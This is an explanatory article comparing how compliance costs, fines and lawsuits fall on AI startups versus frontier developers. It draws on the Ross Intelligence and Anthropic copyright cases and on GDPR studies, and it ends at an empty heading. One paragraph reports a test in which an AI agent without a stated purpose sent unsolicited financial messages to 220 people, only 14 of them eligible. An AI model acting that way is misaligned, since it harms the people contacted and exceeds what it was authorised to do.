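# Do AI rules bind small actors harder than frontier developers?

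## What it means for a rule to weigh more on small actors

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and can afford large legal teams. Small actors are startups, small businesses, open-source developers and individuals that build or use AI without a large legal budget. Copyright, privacy and consumer protection laws apply to both groups, as do many newer AI laws. People who work on AI policy disagree about which group these rules bind harder.

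Critics of regulation say AI rules weigh more on small actors. *The Precautionary Empire* (McCune, 2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that large companies have lawyers, lobbyists and compliance teams and can pay fines that sometimes run to billions of dollars, while the same rules are "often fatal" for startups. The firm invests in startups and so has an interest in that conclusion, but others make the same argument. *California's A.B. 412* (Mullin, 2025), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, says a California bill on disclosing copyrighted training data set an impossible standard that could crush startups. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order against state AI laws, rests partly on the claim that fifty different regimes make compliance harder,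 "particularly for start-ups". David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raised the same objection to a proposed federal safety law in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

The opposite claim is that regulators mostly go after the biggest firms. *The EU's Fine Regime Is a Costly Policy Problem* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, counts more than $7 billion in EU penalties against "Big Tech" in two years and complains that the method of setting fines singles out large American companies. Like McCune, ITIF is critical of these rules, and their complaints are compatible because McCune writes mostly about compliance costs and ITIF mostly about fines.

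### Five measures

"Binding harder" can mean at least five things, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

The most common meaning concerns compliance cost, which is what a firm spends to meet a rule, excluding any penalty for breaking it. A rule is regressive if this cost takes a larger share of revenue from small firms than from large ones. Rules that impose the same duties on every firm are often suspected of this. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) opens with a Hong Kong asset manager that has 38 staff, a compliance consultant two days a month and the same statutory obligations as a global bank. Small firms may also pay more for the same work. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that large firms can afford in-house compliance teams, while small ones must hire outside consultants or build the skills from scratch.

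A fine fixed in dollars takes a larger share of revenue from a small company than from a large one, while a fine set at a percentage of revenue takes the same share from both. The main EU digital laws set maximum fines at between 4 and 20 percent of worldwide turnover, though actual fines can be far lower. A fine's share of revenue also depends heavily on which revenue is counted. ITIF calculated that the €1.2 billion fine the Irish privacy regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 was 1.1 percent of Meta's global revenue, 5.3 percent of its EU revenue and 7.5 percent of what Facebook alone earned in the EU. Global revenue is probably the better guide to whether the fine hurt the company, and EU revenue to whether it made the European market less worth serving.

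A rule's weight also depends on how likely a regulator or plaintiff is to pursue the firm. Fortune (2024) reported that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a conference in 2024 that going after the "mob boss" works better than going after the henchman. An agency that follows this policy will bring few cases against small firms, whatever those firms do.

A firm with large legal resources may be able to contest or delay a case for years, which a small firm can seldom do. Fortune (2021) reported that Google was still fighting EU antitrust cases in court after four years, with $10 billion in fines in dispute. Legal resources can also matter before any fine is imposed. Fortune (2024) described the national authorities that enforce Europe's privacy law as short of money and wary of expensive battles with the largest companies, and reported that meaningful enforcement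 took more than three years to begin.

Finally, exemptions can take a small actor out of a rule altogether. Legislators usually write them as thresholds of revenue, staff, users or computing power above which a duty applies. India's data protection act reserves its heaviest duties for the largest processors of personal data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls that the correct answer to regressive costs, provided the government uses its power to designate firms for that purpose. An exemption helps only a firm that can tell it qualifies, and the firm may need a lawyer to find out.

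The same law can weigh more on small firms by one of these measures and more on large firms by another. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, appears to have put its compliance costs mostly on small firms, but its largest fines have fallen on large ones, including a €1.2 billion fine for Meta.

### Fixed costs, worked through

The argument that rules overburden startups depends mainly on fixed costs, which are about the same whatever the firm's size, such as the cost of a legal review or an audit. Suppose a rule requires an audit and legal advice that together cost $300,000. That is 10 percent of revenue for a firm with $3 million in revenue, and 0.001 percent for a firm with $30 billion.

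If a rule costs a firm a fixed amount F plus a fraction v of its revenue R, the burden as a share of revenue is F/R + v. The fraction v is the same for every firm, but F/R shrinks as revenue grows, so any such rule with a fixed cost is regressive to some degree.

An exemption can change that, and so can a cost that grows faster than revenue. If the rule exempts firms with less than $10 million in revenue, the $3 million firm pays nothing, and firms just above that threshold pay the largest share of their revenue. If the rule replaces the audit with human review of every user complaint, at $10 each, a large firm with many non-paying users might pay a larger share than a small one because it receives more complaints per dollar of revenue. The figures below are invented to show the pattern.

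| Rule | Firm with $3 million revenue | Firm with $12 million revenue | Firm with $30 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 for every firm | 10% | 2.5% | 0.001% |
| $300,000, firms under $10 million exempt | 0% | 2.5% | 0.001% |
| $10 per complaint (1,000, 4,000 and 15 million complaints) | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.5% |

The complaint rule weighs more on the largest firm only because it has no fixed part. With the $300,000 audit added back, the smallest firm again pays more than 10 percent, compared with about half a percent for the largest. A cost that rises with scale therefore protects small firms only if the fixed part is kept small or they are exempt from it.

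A startup with no sales yet has no revenue, so the cost of complying with a rule is better measured against its remaining cash. For a company with $2 million left, the $300,000 audit would cost 15 percent of its cash.

### Compliance labour by firm size

We need evidence to tell whether real compliance costs look like the first row of that table or the second. The broadest US evidence comes from *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023). The European Corporate Governance Institute lists the published journal version under 29 April 2026.

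Theory does not settle whether enforcement falls harder on small firms or large ones. Fines might rise faster than firm size if regulators want to make an example of a large firm, or more slowly if the law caps fines or large firms threaten to sue. Inspectors might concentrate on large firms, or prefer small sites because they are quicker to inspect.

The economists measured the cost of regulation through wages. They used keywords, hand-sorting and language-processing software to judge which of 19,636 tasks in a US government database of occupations had to do with regulation. They then gave each occupation a score based on its tasks, high for compliance officers and lower for nurses, who spend part of their time following privacy and safety rules. Finally, they combined the scores with federal survey data on staff and pay at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to calculate the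 percentage of each firm's wage bill that goes to regulatory work.

The average firm spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill this way on the narrowest definition and 3.33 percent on the broadest, which includes tax compliance. After Congress tightened the rules on credit cards in 2009, the index rose sharply at card issuers and stayed roughly flat at other lenders, as expected. Joseph Kalmenovitz separately estimates, in work summarised in the Kenan Institute's *Up to Code*, that federal paperwork alone takes up 3.2 percent of working hours in an average year. His estimate supports the rough size of these numbers but doesn't show how the burden varies with firm size.

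The share of the wage bill spent on compliance rises with employment, peaks at around 500 staff and then declines. Near the peak, it is about 47 percent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than at the largest. Trebbi, Simkovic and Zhang (2024) describe the same gaps as costs per employee in *Politicians claim regulation hurts small businesses*. Together, the two gaps imply that the share is about a fifth lower at the smallest firms than at the largest, which is the reverse of what critics of regulation usually say.

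Exemptions and economies of scale together can produce this hump. A firm with a handful of employees falls below many thresholds, so few duties apply to it. As it hires, it crosses more thresholds, and its duties grow faster than its payroll. Past about 500 staff, economies of scale outweigh this effect. The firm can afford full-time compliance specialists, and one specialist's work on a rule serves 5,000 employees nearly as well as 500. Trebbi and colleagues found evidence of both effects. The share of compliance spending that goes to specialists almost triples between firms of 50 and firms of 5,000 employees.

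They also tested a rival explanation, that small firms spend little because inspectors ignore them and they skip the rules. They tracked changes in rules and enforcement staffing at twelve federal agencies, then sorted compliance tasks by which of the two affected spending on them. Tasks where spending changed with the rules account for 97 percent of the spending gap between mid-sized firms and the smallest. Spending on tasks where enforcement made the difference hardly varies with firm size.

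The complaint about fifty state regimes seems to have some basis, since firms that operate in several states have higher compliance costs than single-state firms of the same size. But the hump also appears among single-state firms, so differences between states cannot be its main cause.

It is less clear how far this applies to AI. The data end in 2014, before the AI laws now in dispute. The measure excludes the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, as well as the cost of outside lawyers and accountants, which is where *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* locates the small firm's disadvantage. In their summary for the Cato Institute, the economists answer that outside advisers make up only 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing. But those are industry averages, and a ten-person startup may well rely on outside counsel for nearly all its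 legal work. The result also depends on what compliance costs are measured against. A 1995 study by Hopkins, which Trebbi and colleagues cite, measured paperwork and tax compliance costs relative to turnover and found them about twice as high for the smallest firms as for the largest.

The hump also exists partly because legislators exempt small firms from some rules. If an AI law has no such exemption, the low end of the curve is no reason to expect the law to burden small firms lightly. An AI startup with several hundred employees is near the top of the curve, where the critics' complaint fits best.

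### Comparing unlike firms

Most of the public argument about AI rules relies on individual cases, which are harder to interpret than averages over a million workplaces. Firms of different sizes rarely do the same thing. A frontier developer trains a model and serves it to millions of people, while a small actor typically builds one product on someone else's model. If the developer pays a large settlement and the small actor shuts down, the difference may come from their size, but it may equally come from what each did, how strong the claim was or which court heard it.

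The well-known cases are also a skewed sample. Reporters cover a billion-euro fine against Meta but seldom cover a small company that drops a product after a warning letter. Regulators choose targets deliberately, as Khan's remark shows, so a list of enforcement actions reflects an agency's priorities more than how the law treats firms in general. Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, point out that researchers can observe only the firms that lasted long enough, and that most startups fail for reasons of money, market or team. Studies of survivors will therefore understate the damage from a rule that puts firms out of business early, while stories about failed startups will overstate it when the founder blames a regulation for the failure of a product nobody wanted.

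Settlements hide costs for small and large firms alike. The terms are often confidential, and even a published sum leaves out legal fees, management time and any changes the firm made to its product. A small firm may settle for little because it could not afford to present a good defence, while a large one may pay more than it could have owed after a trial, just to end the case. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), also from Andreessen Horowitz, argues that judges face a similar shortage of evidence, since courts that must weigh a state law's costs against its benefits almost never have the data to do it well.

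A rule that weighs more on small firms may still be justified, because small firms can do real harm. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* tested an AI agent on a simulated Hong Kong wealth-management platform. When the configuration didn't state the agent's purpose, as is routine at small firms, the agent sent unsolicited financial messages to 220 people, 14 of whom were eligible to receive them. When the configuration did state the purpose, the same model refused repeated requests to widen the list of recipients.

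A fair comparison would therefore cover firms that did similar things under the same rule, including those that the rule exempted or the regulator ignored as well as those that ended up in court. It would divide compliance costs, penalties and legal fees by the same stated denominator. It would also follow the firms long enough to see who won on appeal and who ran out of money first. Where the records are too incomplete for this, the next best option is to identify which of the five measures a case provides evidence on and leave the other four open.

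## Copyright: Ross Intelligence and Anthropic

US copyright law has no revenue or staff threshold, so a startup and a frontier developer that copy the same text to train AI face the same rules. Two of the best-known cases ended very differently. Ross Intelligence, a small legal-search company, announced its closure seven months after Thomson Reuters sued it, and lost in court years later. Anthropic agreed to pay a group of authors $1.5 billion and kept growing. This contrast fits the claim that large firms can survive lawsuits that close small ones, but the two companies also copied different things for different purposes.

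### How Ross trained its search engine

Ross began in 2014 as a student project at the University of Toronto. It built a search engine that took a legal question in plain English and returned relevant passages from court opinions. LawNext (2020), a legal technology news site, reported that the company raised $4.3 million in 2015 and $8.7 million in 2017, for a total of $13 million.

The engine had to learn which passages answer which questions. Ross already had about ten million court opinions, which are free of copyright, but it needed examples of questions with good and bad answers. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, had something close to that, because its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in an opinion, and link each one to the passage it summarises. Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence, according to the law firm Stevens & Lee's article *Third Circuit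 Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. Ross then turned to LegalEase Solutions, a legal-research contractor that had a Westlaw account.

Next, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), LegalEase and a subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos. Each had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passages were most often the ones that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross trained its engine on these memos. The engine was not generative and only quoted existing opinions.

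### The closure

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020. Ross denied copying anything from Westlaw and asked the court to dismiss the case. At a hearing that November, Judge Leonard Stark asked whether Thomson Reuters was speculating. On 11 December, Ross announced that it would shut its platform at the end of January.

ROSS Intelligence's *Announcement* (2020) blamed the lawsuit. The founders wrote that they had been unable to raise another round of funding and that the company was running out of money. They also wrote that it had insurance for its litigation costs, so legal fees were probably not the main drain on its cash. On their account, Ross could not pay its staff because the suit had put off investors and possible buyers, as they had predicted when Thomson Reuters filed it.

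That account comes from Ross, and there is some reason to doubt it. LawNext (2025) points to a footnote in Thomson Reuters' appeal brief, where the company seems to say that Ross's own executives admitted closing for another reason. This is weak evidence, because the key words are blacked out and Thomson Reuters was Ross's opponent. But Ross's last reported funding round was three years old when it closed, and a startup in that position can run out of money even without a lawsuit.

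The case also shows that private plaintiffs and regulators choose targets differently. Lina Khan wanted the Federal Trade Commission to pursue the "mob boss", whereas a company that owns copyrights has good reason to sue a rival while the rival is small. One Ross investor told The Logic, a Canadian business publication, that the story reflected an endless battle between "incumbents with capital and emerging tech companies". But the suit had some basis. On appeal, Ross stopped disputing that LegalEase had copied headnotes and that Ross was responsible for what LegalEase did.

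### The rulings against Ross

Judge Stephanos Bibas later took over the case, and in September 2023 he decided that a jury should hear it. The court postponed the trial two days before it was due to start, and in February 2025 Bibas reversed himself on nearly every issue. He held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use.

Fair use is a defence that permits some copying of protected work without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, Bibas found for Ross on the nature of the work and the amount taken, and for Thomson Reuters on the other two. Ross had copied the headnotes to make a competing research tool easier to build. Bibas thought this harmed both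 Westlaw's existing market and a potential market for licensing its content as training data. He called the questions "novel and difficult" and let Ross appeal before any trial.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld his ruling on 29 September 2026. It was the first US appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Montgomery-Reeves described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case" that depended on whether the headnotes were original and whether Ross's use of them was fair.

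Copyright protects only original expression, but it requires little originality. Ross argued that headnotes lack even that because Westlaw trains its editors to follow the court's own language. The court found "a creative spark" in them. At the hearing in June, Judge Emil Bove had pointed out that even a headnote close to the original reflects a choice about what matters in the opinion. The 2,243 headnotes were also an easier case than most, because Bibas had taken a batch that Ross's own expert identified and kept only those where the memo question closely matched the headnote and neither looked much like the opinion.

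On fair use, the court relied on Ross's "highly similar purpose" and its aim of competing directly with Westlaw. Ross had run advertisements comparing the two products, its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms did switch. In the transcript of the Third Circuit hearing, *Thomas Reuters Enterprise Centre GMBH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Ross's lawyer, Mark Davies, agreed that the company was a direct competitor. He argued that this was good and that copyright does not exist to protect markets. He also said Ross had copied only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or about 22,000.

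Davies also agreed that Ross could have written its questions from the opinions themselves. Copyright law therefore still allowed Ross to enter legal search, but required it to pay for more original work. The extra cost is hard to estimate because Ross was already paying for 25,000 memos.

The Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger doctrine and did "a disservice to fair use". The group speaks for authors who want their work to circulate widely. Under merger doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, because owning the words would then amount to owning the idea. The doctrine seems to fit headnotes, since a lawyer who restates a rule of law cannot move far from the court's wording without changing the rule. The argument is strongest for headnotes that track the opinion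 closely, and Bibas left those out of his judgment.

Davies also argued at the hearing that it is circular to count lost licensing fees for AI training as market harm, because a copyright owner can always claim that it would have sold a licence for whatever new use the defendant invented. He said that nobody but Ross had used headnotes in this way, but Montgomery-Reeves notes that Thomson Reuters had used them to train its own AI search feature.

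Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* that the Third Circuit refused on 2 December 2026 to rehear the case, and that Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to take it. The courts have so far decided only part of the case, and Ross has yet to face a trial on damages.

### Who paid for Ross's defence

Ross, which has no customers, has now been litigating for almost six years. Insurance paid for the case at first. Ross used that cover to file a counterclaim against Thomson Reuters days after announcing its closure, according to LawNext. For the appeal it hired Pillsbury, a large US law firm. Davies, who argued the case in June 2026, is at White & Case, and Ross's current lawyer, Yaira Dubin, is at Gibson Dunn. It is unclear whether the insurer is still paying, someone else is, or the firms have cut their fees because the case is prominent.

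Law360's case tracker, *Thompson Reuters Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, lists nearly a dozen outside briefs supporting Ross. One came from a group of legal-technology companies and the Free Law Project, a nonprofit. Frank (2025), in *Free Law Project and Legal Tech Innovators File Amicus Brief*, says the case will affect whether new research tools can compete fairly. A small defendant can evidently get good representation once its case matters to a whole industry, but Ross got that help long after it had gone out of business.

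### The authors' suit against Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 over the books it had used to train Claude, its language model. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies from online libraries, and later bought printed books in bulk and scanned them. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, in San Francisco, held that training on the books was fair use, because the model learned from them to produce new text and did not pass copies to users. He held that scanning the books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not, even if the company later trained on some of them.

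Alsup then allowed the three authors to sue on behalf of other copyright owners. This greatly increased Anthropic's potential damages, because US law allows $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic asked an appeals court to step in, arguing that a class of that size put it under heavy pressure to settle. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) dates the settlement's final approval to July 2026.

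The settlement covers about 482,000 books and pays roughly $3,100 per book before legal fees. In the month it settled, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, with revenue running at more than $5 billion a year. The table compares the settlement with those figures and with the damages a jury could have awarded for the same books.

| Comparison | Amount | $1.5 billion as a share of it |
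|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's valuation, September 2025 | $183 billion | 0.8% |
| Funds raised that month | $13 billion | 12% |
| Annual revenue at the August 2025 rate | Just over $5 billion | Just under 30% |
| Minimum damages ($750 a book) | $0.36 billion | About 415% |
| Ordinary maximum ($30,000 a book) | $14.5 billion | 10% |
| Maximum for wilful infringement ($150,000 a book) | $72 billion | 2% |

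The payment looks trivial next to Anthropic's valuation, but as a share of revenue it exceeded the maximum fine under any of the main EU digital laws. Anthropic paid about four times the legal minimum to avoid a risk that could have ended the company. A jury was unlikely to award $72 billion, but even the ordinary maximum award was more than the total Anthropic had just raised.

A startup that had downloaded the same books would have faced the same $362 million minimum, because the statutory minimum is set per work, regardless of the defendant's revenue. Like a fixed cost, it is a heavier burden on smaller companies. In practice, though, such a startup would be too poor to pay, and lawyers who work for a share of the proceeds would have little reason to sue it, so plaintiffs tend to bring large-scale piracy claims against defendants with money.

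### Why the two cases ended differently

Access to capital explains much of the difference between the two cases. Investors put $13 billion into Anthropic while the authors' suit was still open. Ross, which had raised about a thousandth of that sum in total, could not raise another round while Thomson Reuters' suit was open. Investors may have had other doubts about Ross, and Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast. Still, a lawsuit that might cost a few million dollars can make a startup impossible to finance, while a frontier developer can raise money with billions at stake.

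Legal budget in the narrower sense explains less. Ross had insurance, and well-known firms represented it on appeal. More money might have kept the company open until the rulings, but it probably would not have changed them, given what Davies conceded about competition.

Bibas rejected the fair-use defence more than four years after Ross announced its closure, so his ruling cannot have caused the closure, except to the extent that investors expected it. Competition with Westlaw is the best explanation of why Ross lost. Sag (2025), a law professor writing within hours of the ruling, says in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that the real distinction, "if there is one", is that Ross built a directly competing product. A company as large as Thomson Reuters that copied headnotes for a rival service would probably have lost too, though it would still have been in business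 at the time of the ruling.

It is less clear how much the type of AI matters. As the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out, Bibas noted that the case before him involved only non-generative AI, and Alsup's reasoning about new text does not fit a tool that only quotes old opinions. Yet Ross's tool never showed its users a headnote, which ought to have counted in its favour. Lawyers disagree about how far the case applies to generative AI. Sag thought that Bibas's decision might help companies such as OpenAI, which do not compete so directly with the newspapers suing them. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, takes the opposite view of the appeal ruling.

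Piracy is the main reason the two cases are not directly comparable. On training, the issue they share, Anthropic won and Ross lost. Anthropic paid the $1.5 billion because of how it obtained books, not for the conduct that destroyed Ross. Ross's way of obtaining the headnotes did have something in common with piracy, since it used a contractor after Thomson Reuters had refused it a licence. Thomson Reuters argued that this showed bad faith.

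Small defendants can also win. In April 2026 the Third Circuit sided with UpCodes, a startup that publishes building codes online, against an organization whose technical standards it had copied. Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, reports that the court found the use transformative and upheld a refusal to block it. Davies opened his argument for Ross with that decision but still lost.

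### Licences and precedents

Firms can avoid such suits by buying licences, which is easier for large firms. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years. That is about $50 million a year, nearly four times the total Ross had raised, for one publisher's content. Stevens & Lee expected a ruling for Thomson Reuters to speed up the move to licensing. If it does, developers that want to train on a broad range of current text will have to pay sums that few startups can afford.

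Ross, though, was blocked by Thomson Reuters' refusal to sell to it, not by price. An owner can turn away a competitor of any size. A startup with a narrow product may also need only a small collection, not a deal on OpenAI's scale. Under Alsup's ruling, it can buy printed books and scan them, at a cost that rises with the number of books.

Court rulings can help small firms, because one defendant pays the legal costs of a precedent that others can use for free. Two days after Alsup's decision, another California judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar suit. Any startup can now cite both decisions, but their value is limited because one trial judge's ruling does not bind another. Chhabria also wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and that the writers suing Meta had not produced evidence of harm to their market.

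Anthropic settled its case before an appeals court could turn Alsup's view of training into binding law. The Ross decision does bind federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, so a case against a startup that closed in 2021 has set a stronger precedent against AI developers than Anthropic's partial victory set in their favour. Dubin, who represents Ross, said the ruling exposes developers to severe liability, according to Faisal. She has an interest in the case, but a startup that trains on a competitor's material does now have less room to argue fair use in those states.

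### The suits against OpenAI and Microsoft

The next major precedent may come from New York. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and the courts have since combined its case with suits by authors and other news publishers. The combined suits were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. OpenAI has kept releasing models throughout the litigation, whereas Ross shut its platform within nine months of being sued.

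OpenAI also has the support of the US Justice Department, which filed a statement in its favour in 2026. Ross drew the Third Circuit's attention to the statement. Thomson Reuters replied in September that it did not support Ross's fair-use defence (Law360, *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*), and the court ruled against Ross later that month. If OpenAI wins and an appeals court agrees, startups in New York can rely on the result without having paid for the litigation. The result may do very little, though, for startups that compete with the owner of their training data, as Ross did.

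## European privacy law: compliance costs and fines by firm size

The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, provides broader evidence than lawsuits like those against Ross and Anthropic, which depend heavily on what each company did. It applies to more than 20 million firms, and economists have compared large samples of them before and after it took effect in May 2018. Several of their studies support the view that it cost small firms more relative to their size. The large companies with the biggest fines have so far paid little of the money.

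The law covers any organisation in the EU that handles personal data, and foreign companies that sell to people there. An organisation needs a legal basis, such as consent, for each use of the data. It must keep the data secure, document what it does with them, assess risky uses in advance and report breaches. It must also answer people who ask to see, correct, delete or transfer their data, and some organisations must appoint a data protection officer. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

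The GDPR's maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of annual revenue, whichever is higher, so it is €20 million for any firm with revenue below €500 million. That is 20 percent of revenue for a firm with €100 million and nearly seven times the revenue of a firm with €3 million. Regulators must keep fines proportionate, so a small firm is very unlikely to face the maximum, but its fine isn't capped at 4 percent of revenue. The EU AI Act, by contrast, applies the lower of its two limits to small firms. The GDPR also has few exemptions for small firms. Those with fewer than 250 staff don't have to keep full records of their data use unless they handle personal data regularly, as most firms with customers or employees do.

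### Profits

The best-known estimate of the GDPR's effect on profits exists in two versions with very different numbers. In the first, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) used the accounts of patenting firms in 61 countries from 2011 to 2020. They measured a firm's exposure to the GDPR by the share of its industry's output in its country that went to the EU in 2010. If the law was costly, the profits of more exposed firms should have fallen relative to those of other firms from 2018. They found an average fall of 8 percent in profits and 2 percent in sales.

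The economists counted a firm as small if it had fewer than 500 employees. Across all industries, size made little difference: profits fell by 8.5 percent at small and medium-sized firms and 7.9 percent at large ones, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the GDPR, which reported the paper's figures. The gap was wider in information technology, where profits fell by 12.5 percent at small firms and showed no statistically significant fall at large ones. The paper's abstract describes the fall at small technology firms as almost double the average, but on these figures it is about one and a half times the average.

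In the more cautious published version, *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) found that profits fell by 2.1 percent at exposed technology firms and that sales did not change. They found no significant effect on profits across their full sample.

The smaller figure comes from several changes in method. The published study leaves out EU firms, because a European downturn would hurt them whether or not the GDPR existed. It measures exposure to the law by sales to consumers only, since the law concerns personal data and most sales between businesses involve little of it. It also covers 22 industries instead of 35 and adds controls for EU demand and for worldwide trends in each industry. The new exposure measure and the industry controls seem more likely to have lowered the figure than the exclusion of EU firms, because the 2022 paper had already tested that exclusion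 and got a similar result for profits.

The 8 percent and 2.1 percent figures also measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that the estimate shrank. The 8 percent is the effect on a firm with average exposure in any industry, while the 2.1 percent applies to technology firms and compares levels of exposure one standard deviation apart. The full-sample estimates are more comparable, and there a large effect in 2022 became one that Frey and Presidente could not distinguish from zero.

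The evidence on costs fits a one-time adjustment. Non-recurring expenses rose by about a fifth at the more exposed technology firms and wage bills by about a tenth, while ordinary operating costs did not rise. Profits began to fall in 2017, when firms were preparing for the law, and the effect on profits was no longer significant from 2019. But the evidence that the effect faded is weak, because the sample has only half as many observations for 2019 as for earlier years and almost none for 2020.

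The published results on firm size are mixed. When Frey and Presidente sorted firms by sales, small and large ones fared alike. When they sorted by staff, profits fell by about two percentage points more at small firms than at large ones. When they sorted by assets, only small firms had a significant fall. Their database contains too many large, old and productive firms and too few weak ones, so it provides little evidence about a startup with ten employees. They warn about this in the text, but write in the abstract, without qualification, that smaller companies bore the main burdens. The evidence supports the weaker claim that small technology firms probably lost more, by an uncertain amount, for a year or two.

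### Data storage and production costs

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider to compare firms that operated only within the EU with similar firms that operated only in the US. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less processing than the US firms, after accounting for earlier differences between the two groups.

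The economists then estimated how much more expensive data would have to become to make firms cut back by that much. In a version revised in February 2026, they put the increase at 22 percent on average and 28 percent for software firms. Storage makes up less than a quarter of the combined cost of storing and processing data, so that combined cost rose by only 3.9 percent. Because most firms spend far more on wages, buildings and equipment than on data, total production costs rose by 0.6 percent in software, 0.2 percent in services and 0.1 percent in manufacturing.

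For a software firm with €3 million in annual costs, 0.6 percent is €18,000 a year. Few startups would close over that sum. But the estimate covers only costs that vary with production, not the cost of setting up compliance, which is likely to be the larger problem for a new firm.

Demirer and colleagues also found what they call suggestive evidence that the cost of data rose less for firms with more employees. If this holds up, the disadvantage of small firms goes beyond fixed costs, and v in the formula F/R + v is higher for smaller firms instead of the same for all. The comparison doesn't extend to companies such as Meta or Google because the study excludes multinationals.

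The surveys that Demirer and colleagues cite give rough estimates of total compliance costs, from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for large ones, about 41 times as much. Large companies often have hundreds of times the revenue of small ones, so these costs probably take up a larger share of revenue at small companies. The $1.7 million figure can't be typical of very small firms, since many have less revenue than that.

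### Websites drop small vendors

Most websites rely on outside companies to place advertisements, count visitors or host content, and many of these vendors collect personal data. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020) tracked the vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the GDPR took effect.

In the first week after the GDPR took effect, websites cut the average number of vendors they used for EU users by 15 percent, from about 14.4 to 12.4. The number of advertising vendors fell by 24 percent, and privacy compliance tools were the only category that grew. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. A small vendor can lose customers in this way even if it fully complies with the law.

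The increase in concentration was mostly temporary. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the published version, reports that the changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018 but persisted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators examined most closely. Websites may have cut vendors when they feared penalties and taken them back when few came. If so, stricter enforcement would have made the GDPR harder on small vendors.

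Johnson told AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, that lawmakers should consider the effects of privacy law on competition and how to mitigate them. He does not treat the result as an argument against privacy law.

### Apps and their developers

Many mobile apps come from individuals and small companies. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the GDPR took effect. In the paper's model of the market, the GDPR eventually reduces both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

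The number of new apps that became successful also fell, by more than 40 percent, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, which suggests that the losses were not limited to worthless apps. The same summary notes that apps became less intrusive, although Yun (2024), in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation*, points out that this trend had already begun.

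It is harder to show that the GDPR caused apps to leave the Google Play Store. Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns, in a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), object that the study has no control group of similar apps that the law did not affect. Without one, the study cannot separate the GDPR's effect from that of anything else that happened on the Play Store around May 2018. They think other changes in the store may explain the exits better and that the study probably overestimates the law's role. The French privacy regulator, CNIL, similarly describes the result as based on Google's own actions.

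The objection is strongest for the exits, because a store can remove many old apps at once. It is weaker for the fall in new apps, which lasted several quarters, though a change in Google's rules could have discouraged new developers too. The study is reasonable evidence that small developers had a bad year in 2018, but it does little to show how much of that was due to the GDPR.

### Why small firms might pay more

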